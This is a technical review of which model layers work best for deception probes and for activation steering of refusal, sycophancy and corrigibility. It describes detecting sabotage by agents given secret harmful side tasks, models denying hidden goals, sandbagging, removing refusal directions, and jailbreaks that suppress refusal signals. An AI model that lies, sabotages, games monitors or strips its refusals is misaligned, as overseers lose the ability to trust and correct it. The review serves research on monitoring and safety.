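The detector built from the ten characters probably does not belong at layer 40. There it flags 88% of the lies and almost none of the honest replies in which the model says that it knows the answer, but it also flags 95% of the honest denials. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies are denials, so these mistakes barely lower the balanced accuracy. Overall, the detector catches about 122 lies and wrongly flags about 128 honest replies, which makes its false positive rate on this set about 6%, not 1%.

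A rule that flags every denial of knowledge, without using any activations, has a balanced accuracy of 0.916, slightly higher than the detector's, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only the 190 replies with identical wording, the detector's AUROC at layer 40 fell to 0.712, within the range that random directions reach. The detector's balanced accuracy also peaks narrowly at layer 40, dropping to 0.745 at layer 36 and 0.757 at layer 44.

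A test set for comparing layers needs honest replies worded like the lies. If one layer does much better than its neighbors, it should be tested again on new data before anyone relies on it.

Depth seems to have a quite different effect when the wording is held constant. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial into the model's reply after 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, and used the difference between the mean activations as a direction. On the 190 identical replies, this direction separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.53 at layer 20, 0.65 at layer 24, 0.72 at layer 28 and 0.78 at layer 32. The AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 at every later layer they tested. This suggests that information about whether Llama knows an answer becomes readable between about 25% and 40% depth and remains so until the end. The evidence is not conclusive because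 the lies and honest denials answer different questions, so the direction may partly reflect their topics. On Gemma, the direction did no better than random directions at the middle layer, but that test included only 34 lies.

### When a probe fails on a new kind of lie

If a probe fails on an unfamiliar kind of deception, the layer may lack the information, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested these explanations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B by training a probe on role-playing lies and applying it to three of Apollo's other test sets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on those sets at the same layer scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the layer contained information that the role-playing probe had not learned to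 use.

Yoo and Skapars then tried to improve the probe without changing the layer. They expressed the activations in terms of 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for a small group of components that carried over to the new lies. With about 14 components, a probe still trained only on role-playing scored 0.832 on sandbagging. That score is an upper limit, because the search chose the components using labeled examples of sandbagging, which a developer facing an unknown kind of lie would not have. When a language model instead chose the components from descriptions of what each one represents, without examples of the new lies, the score on sandbagging was 0.662. On the harder insider-trading set, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881.

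Natarajan and colleagues got similar results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A probe trained with Apollo's instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten sets of deceptive replies, while probes trained on the test sets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. Using the best instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers could identify the best instructions only after seeing the results. With a single pair of instructions chosen on validation data, the average was 0.721.

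A probe can also fail because its training data leave out a kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, a layer chosen for its performance on plain true and false statements. Probes trained on such statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. When the training data also included sycophantic lies and the other kinds of lie, probes at the same layer did well on all of them.

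Searching every layer does not make up for unsuitable training data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports a search over all 64 layers of Qwen3-32B and ten wordings of the training instructions, which selected layer 47. The probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on role-playing lies, 0.61 on common misconceptions and 0.55 on replies about politically sensitive topics, where the model conceals facts it has learned.

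In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) first gave their probes only the text and word probabilities of replies from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They then added layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. On instructed lies, that first layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Very late layers therefore contain most of what a probe needs to detect these lies, at least when it can also use the text. The experiment does not show how well a middle layer would work alone, because the probes always included the late ones. With all layers and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used for training and 0.67 on new kinds. For deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions, adding layers made detection slightly worse.

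### Sabotage by agents

An agent that sabotages a task takes actions the user didn't ask for, often over many steps. *Telling FIBS* tests probes for detecting sabotage on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of simulated tasks in which some agents receive secret instructions to complete a harmful side task. The probes were trained on 163,016 labeled transcripts, most of them ordinary conversations followed by a question about whether the assistant had been truthful.

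The probes judge each step indirectly, using a follow-up question. After the step, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and write the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The step's score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. Steps from the start of the side task onward count as positive. Earlier steps and all steps by honest agents count as negative, so a probe could not do well just by detecting that an agent has secret instructions.

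All the probes read activations from six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% depth. The simplest design fits a linear probe at each layer and averages the outputs of those with a training loss below 0.6 (guessing would give 0.69). The most complex is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, and cost far more to run. Those monitors were not given the agents' system prompts or reasoning, which the activations can reflect, so the probes' small advantage may come from better information as much as from better detection.

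The same probes did well on lies that no one could identify from the transcript. Two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one of them had one. The transformer probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues had found much weaker results on 13 models whose written reasoning confirmed the beliefs they denied. Detectors that use activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. *Telling FIBS* used more varied training data, larger probes and several layers at once, so its better results can't be attributed to the choice of depth.

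For deception too, a probe with a very high AUROC can still detect poorly at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a linear probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash as the model processes transcripts of agents that ran on Google's Gemini. The probe has an AUROC of 0.979 on falsified claims, but it catches 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on four models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest replies in each test set. Every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model.

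### Does a layer chosen on simple lies remain the best?

The Llama results show that instructed lies are not a safe stand-in for strategic deception when choosing which layer to probe. Layer 40 beats layer 20 by 0.02 on instructed lies, but the layer 40 probe is worse than guessing on insider trading. These results come from one probe recipe on one model, and the detector built from 25 role-played characters did not have the same problem.

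Researchers have also chosen widely varying depths for detecting deception. Apollo's probe reads at 28% depth, Ying and colleagues chose 41% in the same 70B model, Yoo and Skapars read layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B (47%), and the sweep on Qwen3-32B led to a choice of 73%. These choices come from different models and selection data, so they do not establish a common best depth.

A study would settle this question if it chose a layer using instructed lies and then tested every layer on several kinds of strategic deception, at the strict false positive rate of a real monitor. Al Zami and colleagues come closest, with 16 depths in each of four models, but they report detection rates at a fixed threshold for only a few of those depths. Studies of sabotage by agents fall further short. The *Telling FIBS* probes combine six depths and the *AgentDecept* probe reads one, and nobody appears to have published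 a layer-by-layer comparison at a 1% false positive rate.

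## At which depths does steering change refusal?

The best layer for steering refusal is usually found between one third and two thirds of the way through the model. This pattern is weaker than it looks, because the best layers for the three largest models in the best-known study all fall outside that range, and several searches excluded early or late layers from the start. Steering early layers can ruin the model's text, but steering late layers has worked almost as well as steering middle ones.

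### How to find a refusal direction and choose its layer

Most of this work goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who looked for a single direction behind refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their search has five steps:

1. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model. At every layer, they save the activations of the template tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the user's message and open the assistant's reply. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.
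2. For each combination of layer and template token, they take the difference of means between the harmful and the harmless instructions. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidate directions.
3. They test what each candidate does to the model's behavior on new instructions. Adding it at its own layer should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model refuse fewer harmful ones.
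4. They discard candidates that fail to cause refusal when added, that come from the last 20% of layers, or that have large side effects. The side effect is the change in next-token probabilities on harmless requests when the direction is missing. It must stay below 0.1 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
5. From the remaining candidates, they keep the one whose removal lowers refusal most.

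Generating full replies for every candidate would be slow, so Arditi and colleagues use a shortcut. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot", and convert the total p into log-odds:

refusal score = log(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0 means that the model is as likely to refuse as not, and p = 0.9 gives a score of 2.2.

This shortcut is one reason to exclude the last layers. A direction near the output might represent only the word "I", and adding it would make the model output that word without any decision to refuse. The exclusion is a design choice, so the study provides no evidence that the last layers are bad places to steer refusal.

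Removing the chosen direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it at the layer it came from made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to give three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Later methods often keep the same candidates but change the test. *COSMIC* (2025) also considers every layer and the last five template tokens. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model family, instead chooses the layer where a harmfulness direction has the highest AUROC, layer 15, and steers there. This takes much less compute, but it assumes that a layer with a good detector is also a good place to intervene.

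### Which layers does the search choose?

The table lists the layers that Arditi and colleagues selected. The numbering here starts at 0, so 12 layers run before layer 12.

| Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
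| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% |

Ten of the 13 layers are in the middle third of the model. The other three are from the models with 70 billion parameters or more, and they are early in the two Llama models and late in Qwen 72B. The search for Qwen 72B could not go past layer 63, so an even later layer might have done better. Three models are too few to show a trend with size, but they are a reason not to assume that a much larger model will follow the pattern of the small ones.

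Relative depth doesn't carry over reliably between models in the same family either. The chosen layer is at 44% of the depth in Llama-2 7B, 65% in 13B and 26% in 70B. A developer who found the best layer in a small model and used the same relative depth in a larger one could be off by a third of the larger model's layers.

The table also shows which layer the best direction came from, but that may not be the best layer for adding it. The last step of the search ranks candidate directions by the effect of removing each one at all layers. Adding a direction at its own layer only has to produce a minimum refusal score. In Llama-3 8B, the chosen direction passed easily, with an average score of 7.7 on harmless requests, or a refusal probability above 99.9%. In Llama-3 70B, the score was 0.13, or about 53%. Layer 25 barely passed in that model, so a developer who wants to strengthen refusal might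 find a better layer.

Refusal also doesn't seem to depend on any single layer. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by intervening at all 32 layers and then at all except layer 12, the source of that model's refusal direction. Leaving out layer 12 made no difference. The middle layers may be convenient for changing refusal without being the only layers that produce it.

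### Steering early, middle and late layers

A more direct test is to steer at different depths and compare the results. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) did this for the problem of chat models refusing some harmless requests because of their wording. For example, Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room.

SCANS computes the difference between the model's mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions at every layer. To decide where to steer, Cao and colleagues split the layers into three equal groups, find the main direction in each group, and use the model's unembedding step to see which tokens that direction makes more likely. In Llama-2-7B, the direction from layers 10 to 20 favored "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot". The early and late groups gave no recognizable refusal words, so SCANS steers the middle group.

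To choose the steering direction, SCANS adds a word of agreement such as "Sure" after the request and measures how the activations change. It steers toward refusal if the change resembles the average change for harmful requests, and away from refusal otherwise.

Across four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, SCANS lowered refusals of harmless questions that contain alarming words by 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest. It also raised the share of harmful questions that Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, refused in one set from 76% to 98%. But Llama-2-7B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmful questions fell from 100% to 93.5%.

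Cao and colleagues then steered the early and late groups instead. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Layers steered | Perplexity | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 7.8 | 58.0% | 53.7% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | Early | 2,946 | – | – | – |
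| Llama-2-7B | Middle | 9.3 | 9.2% | 0.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Late | 8.2 | 12.0% | 7.0% | 95.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 7.3 | 20.8% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Early | 15,433 | – | – | – |
| Vicuna-7B | Middle | 11.5 | 5.6% | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Late | 7.9 | 7.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% |

Early steering did so much damage that Cao and colleagues didn't report refusal rates for it. Late steering removed nearly as many false refusals as middle steering, and it raised Vicuna's perplexity by only 7%, compared with 57% for middle steering. However, middle steering was better at keeping Vicuna's refusals of harmful requests. Late steering worked well even though the late layers' direction produced no refusal words, so the vocabulary test is a doubtful way to rule out layers.

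Side effects could determine which layers to steer. When the middle layers were steered, Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 47.2% to 40.5%, while the 13B version's score fell by only 0.6 points. Comparing MMLU scores under middle and late steering would show whether late layers' advantage in perplexity extends to knowledge.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, choose layers with a simple rule. They project the average harmful activation and the average harmless activation onto one common direction, and steer only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs:

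(average harmful activation · d) × (average harmless activation · d) < 0

The method steers a layer whose projections are 3 and −2 but not one whose projections are 8 and 2, although the second gap is larger. A probe can separate the second pair just as easily by shifting its constant b, so the rule can exclude layers that work well for detection.

In Qwen2.5-7B, both projections are near zero in the early layers and have clearly opposite signs in the middle layers. The separation weakens toward the output. Dang and Ngo measured success by how far steering weakened refusal, so their success rates are only indirect evidence about strengthening it. Their results on side effects are more useful. An older method that steers every layer reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 88% to 0%, while Selective Steering left it at 88%.

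That result can't be attributed to the choice of layers alone, because Selective Steering also rotates the activation without changing its length, while the older method distorts the length. A variant of the older method that distorts the length in the same way also preserved Gemma-2-9B's scores on five general tests, so there is more than one way to avoid the damage.

Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, provide another example of intervening at a middle layer, though a weak one. They wanted vision-language models to decline questions about private facts that the models should forget. Their method changes one weight matrix at a single layer to move the activations for those questions toward those for people the model has never seen. In Qwen3-VL-4B, 4.6% of sampled replies contained refusals with layer 16, 8.0% with layer 17 and 7.8% with layer 18, so they chose layer 17.

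The difference between layers 17 and 18 is too small to matter. Guang and colleagues searched only intermediate layers, so their result can't show that the middle is better than the rest of the model. Steering was also only the first of two stages. In the 8B version, an automated judge rated how well the model declined these questions and avoided revealing the facts, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score was 0.38 with steering alone, 0.27 with reinforcement learning alone and 3.01 with both.

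### Is judging a request harmful the same as refusing it?

A model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless, or answer one that it represents as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found harmfulness and refusal represented at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the representations of harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, they resembled those of harmless requests that the model answers. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

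In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Steering along either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction did not change it.

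This test is good evidence that the directions differ, but it doesn't prove that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment. "No" is a refusal-like word, so the direction may make that answer more likely regardless of the model's judgment. A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing refusal tokens directly.

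The separation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on depth. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B in *HARC*. The directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate in layers 20 to 28. Steering at layer 12 would probably change both the model's judgment of harm and its tendency to refuse. A developer who wants to change only one of them would have a better chance in the later layers. This prediction is based on the angles between the directions and still needs to be tested by steering at both depths.

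Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks can suppress a model's refusal and harmfulness signals separately. At layer 27, a role-play attack suppressed only the refusal signal, an attack that rewords the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and one that hides the request in code suppressed both. Once the model began writing a harmful answer, both signals returned, strongly for the role-play and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. A monitor that reads only one of these signals in the prompt would therefore miss either the role-play attack or the rewording attack.

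The later study *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) raises doubts about the harmfulness direction itself. It measured the direction at the last token of the instruction in 75 separately trained models, and in 71 of them the identity of that token explained the readings. For example, if harmful examples more often end without a period, a difference of means at that token will partly detect punctuation. Chua and colleagues read the direction at the same position and took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so their results could include the same error.

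The harmfulness direction probably tracks more than punctuation. After the researchers corrected for the final token, prompt scores from identically trained models still had an average correlation of 0.74. Punctuation also wouldn't easily explain why steering changes the model's answer about harm. Anyone who repeats these measurements should still give the harmful and harmless prompts the same endings.

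### Does refusal steering leave other safety behavior intact?

Models refuse for many reasons, such as safety policy, lack of ability or an unclear request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing harmless requests, so a more specific direction may not be enough to fix false refusals without side effects.

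In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé examined a side effect of steering that standard tests miss. They used five steering methods to reduce false refusals in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested the models' general ability, their refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, and their refusal of the same requests with a jailbreak in front. For most of the methods, the training examples included correct refusals of harmful requests, so that steering wouldn't simply make the model more compliant.

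The first two checks mostly went well, but the third did not. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with a difference of means reduced the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests from 97% to 93%. When a jailbreak preceded the request, the share fell from 55% to 27%. All five methods reduced the share of safe replies to jailbreaks in all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The SCANS results above come from plainly worded harmful requests, so SCANS could have the same problem.

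Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason. At layer 20, the activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak in front were close to those for harmless requests. Steering in a direction that moves falsely refused requests toward compliance will therefore move the jailbroken harmful requests too.

It is unclear whether a different layer would avoid this. Goyal and Daumé searched every layer and the last five tokens, and selected the combination that most increased compliance with falsely refused requests relative to harmful ones. They don't report which layers they selected. The harmful requests in that search contained no jailbreaks, so they could have passed over a layer that protects against jailbreaks in favor of one that doesn't. Developers can add jailbreaks to the examples they use to choose a layer, although Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known attacks may not protect against new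 ones.

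## At which depths does steering change honesty, sycophancy and other behaviors?

Steering changes sycophancy, hallucination and related behaviors most at about 35% to 50% depth in most of the open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters where researchers have compared layers, but in Qwen2.5 7B the most effective layers are at 63% to 70%. Within one model, the most effective layers for different behaviors are usually no more than a few layers apart. Researchers know much less about how side effects vary with depth, because few studies measure them at more than one layer.

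### Early methods: attention heads and whole layers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful by steering attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. The model has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer. They trained a linear probe on each head's output to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did no better than guessing, while the best one, on a head in layer 14, reached 83% accuracy. The informative heads were mostly in the early and middle layers.

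Li and colleagues then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes:

head output becomes head output + a·σ·v

Here v is the difference between the head's mean activations on true and false answers, and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along v. Multiplying by σ scales the steering to how much each head normally varies. With a = 15, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 49%. Stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but doesn't help the user.

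In a separate comparison, steering the selected heads produced 45% truthful answers, while steering every head produced 37%, each at its best strength. The choice of direction mattered about as much as the choice of heads, since using the probe's weights as the direction v produced 36%. Li and colleagues chose the heads by how well a probe could read them, so their results don't show whether choosing heads by their effect on the answers would work better.

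Panickssery and colleagues steered the whole residual stream with contrastive activation addition and chose the layer by how much steering there changed the model's answers. Across seven behaviors, steering had the largest effect at layer 13 of 32 and neighboring layers in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in Llama 2 13B Chat.

The size of the effect varied widely between behaviors. At layer 13 of the 13B model, steering moved the average probability of the corrigible answer (accepting correction or shutdown) from 0.57 down to 0.45 or up to 0.83. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60.

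Panickssery and colleagues also added the vectors from layer 13 of the 7B model at other layers. The vectors worked at least as well at some earlier layers, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. This may be because later layers are harder to steer, or because the same vector is a proportionally smaller change there.

### Why steering strength has to be normalized

Activations get longer with depth, by about 4.5% per layer in the older model GPT-2 XL. At that rate, a vector from layer 13 would be about 16% smaller relative to the activations at layer 17, which seems too little to explain a steep drop. Panickssery and colleagues still warn that using one multiplier at every layer could have skewed their choice of the best layer.

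Relative size matters because layer normalization rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly standard length before it reaches attention or the MLP. If the original activation is long, an added vector of fixed length makes up a smaller part of the input to either one.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) provides figures for an example. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the typical activation has a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to the activation:

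- At layer 22, the added vector is 30/75 = 40% as long as the activation, and it turns the activation by about 22 degrees.
- At layer 24, it is 30/188 = 16% as long, and it turns the activation by about 9 degrees.

Layer 24 would look harder to steer even if both layers responded equally to equal turns. To apply the same relative change there, the researcher would need a vector of length 75. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds this correction into the steering formula, where |h| is the activation's length and v has length 1:

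h becomes h + a·|h|·v

At every layer, a = 0.4 makes the added vector 40% as long as the activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a similar correction to compare models, because activations also tend to be longer in larger models.

However, steering at the same relative strength can have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* multiplies its steering coefficients by the typical activation length, so its vectors were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22. The model's text became incoherent at layer 24. A fair sweep should therefore try several relative strengths at each layer and compare layers at the same level of side effects.

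Very strong steering has diminishing influence on the later layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that, because of layer normalization, the total that later layers add to the residual stream stays below a fixed limit, however large the steering strength becomes. The steering vector keeps growing with strength, so it eventually outweighs everything the later layers add.

### Seven behaviors in four models

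Raj used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviors in four chat models, with the two-stage search over layers and strengths described earlier. The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making up information), corrigibility, survival instinct (preferring to keep operating), myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) and AI coordination (favoring cooperation with other AI systems). The table gives the selected layers, with Raj's relative depths in brackets.

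| Behavior | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 (39%) | 16 (52%) | 13 (42%) | 18 (67%) |
| Refusal | 13 (42%) | 13 (42%) | 13 (42%) | 18 (67%) |
| Hallucination | 13 (42%) | 13 (42%) | 13 (42%) | 18 (67%) |
| Corrigibility | 13 (42%) | 14 (45%) | 13 (42%) | 18 (67%) |
| Survival instinct | 11 (35%) | 13 (42%) | 15 (48%) | 19 (70%) |
| Myopic reward | 13 (42%) | 12 (39%) | 13 (42%) | 18 (67%) |
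| AI coordination | 13 (42%) | 13 (42%) | 13 (42%) | 17 (63%) |

In the three models with 32 layers, the search selected layer 13 in 15 of 21 cases. The layers selected in Qwen2.5 have higher numbers, even though it has only 28 layers. Some of this difference could come from steering strength. Raj gives all seven vectors the same length within a layer, but that length varies from layer to layer, and so does its size relative to the activations. Trying several strengths in the second stage reduces this problem, but the first sweep, which determines which layers the second stage tests, uses only strengths of −1 and +1.

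Steering worked almost as well on held-out questions, raising the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

Keeping the models' other abilities intact was harder. Raj checked each of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction against the limits on accuracy loss in three general tests. The last column counts the settings that still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit when tested on new data.

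| Permitted loss | Combinations where some steering was possible | Settings that passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (77%) |

The 1-point results may be too pessimistic. A setting passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is within the limit, and with at most 1,500 questions per test, some harmless settings will fail by chance.

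Steering within the limit still harmed abilities outside the three tests. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on grade-school math fell by 10 percentage points on average, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. The math result is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 drops were statistically clear. Both effects tended to grow with relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the rise in perplexity and 0.57 for the drop in math accuracy (1 would mean that the effect always grows with strength).

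A layer chosen on multiple-choice questions may not work as well for written replies. In Raj's experiments, another model graded written replies from 0 to 4 for sycophancy. The average score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with steering away from sycophancy and 2.77 with steering toward it. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered.

### Why do some sycophancy studies choose later layers?

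*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) selected layer 24 or 28 of 32 (75% or 88% depth) in every model it tested. It tried only layers 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, and chose the layer and steering strength that together gave the lowest sycophancy rate on 72 questions. Raj instead searches for a layer where steering can both increase and decrease the behavior.

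That difference could explain much of the disagreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that three models responded most strongly to sycophancy steering around layer 20, but steering there in either direction seemed to make them less sycophantic. A search that rewards only a lower sycophancy rate could pick such a layer even if steering there mostly disrupts the answer. The paper instead chose the layer with the widest usable range in both directions, which gave layers 12 and 13 in two models of about 7B or 8B parameters and layer 15 in a 3B model.

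Another explanation is that sycophancy isn't a single behavior. Raj measures whether a model agrees with an opinion the user has stated. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user challenges it. It compares steering in the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Probes could detect sycophancy in all three, but steering worked only in a few middle-layer heads, according to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). That second paper itself found no usable direction for this kind of sycophancy in the two models it tested.

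These failures don't rule out steering the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* steered with probe weights, which Li and colleagues had found less effective than a difference of means for steering truthfulness.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning, which gives steering many more tokens in which to damage the text. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on six behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. They scaled each steering vector to the average length of the activation vectors, then multiplied it by factors from −1.5 to 1.5.

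They discarded every output that didn't follow the required answer format and used the discarded share as a measure of damage. For their main comparisons, they considered only strengths at which steering added less than 10% to that share.

| Model | Layers tried | Layer used | Problems with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15, 20 and 25 of 32 | 15 (47%) | Higher perplexity in 9 of 12 tests |
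| Qwen3-14B | 20 and 32 of 40 | 20 (50%) | More damaged outputs than with the alternative below |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 and 21 of 24 | 20 (83%) | Almost all outputs broken for refusal, prompt injection and wealth seeking |
| QwQ-32B | 32 and 50 of 64 | 32 (50%) | No effect on survival instinct |

In the three models where the tested layers were far apart, the researchers used the earliest one. They tested no layer shallower than 47% depth, so an earlier layer might have done better. The failures in gpt-oss-20b may come more from depth than from the model, since both tested layers are in its last fifth.

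Kortukov and colleagues suggest that steering damages outputs partly because steering vectors usually come from finished answers. Such a vector may capture signs that the behavior has already appeared in the text rather than the model's tendency to produce it later. In support, they found that probes trained on final answers predicted the outcome poorly from early reasoning. Probes trained on every sentence of the reasoning and answer correctly predicted the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time.

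Their alternative doesn't change the activations. The model writes ten candidates for each next sentence, a probe predicts where each would lead, and the system keeps the candidate with the best score. The DeepSeek model wrongly sided with the user in a personal dispute 70% of the time without this method. Selecting against that behavior lowered the rate to 14%, and selecting for it raised the rate to 94%. The method still does some damage, since 8% and 15% of the outputs in those two tests had the wrong format. Writing ten candidates also takes much more compute than adding a vector.

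### Unintended changes in other behavior

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered harmfulness, hallucination and bias in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and checked what else changed. They call the unintended change entanglement and calculate it as

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without steering)²)

over all the tests that steering wasn't meant to affect. If three scores change by 0, 3 and −12 points, the entanglement is about 7. Squaring stops gains from canceling losses and gives large changes more weight.

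Social behaviors such as sycophancy changed most, along with moral and political judgments. The largest average changes were above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2%. A developer who runs only reasoning tests would therefore miss most side effects. Some changes were hard to predict; for example, steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

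Siu and colleagues searched every second layer between about 25% and 80% depth but report side effects only for the settings they selected. Raj tested the effect of depth more directly by steering one behavior and measuring the other six at seven depths. The added vector was always 20% as long as the typical activation. The average unintended change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths.

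The 42% depth is also the one the search selected most often in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Steering at another layer would probably reduce both the intended change and the unintended ones. The averages cover only unintended changes, so they don't show which depth gives the best ratio of intended to unintended changes.

### Small changes to the input

Typing errors and rewording can weaken steering. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested this in five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Automated attacks replaced words with synonyms or altered characters, searching for edits that preserved a question's meaning but made the steered model least likely to give the intended answer. The results therefore describe bad cases, not ordinary typing errors.

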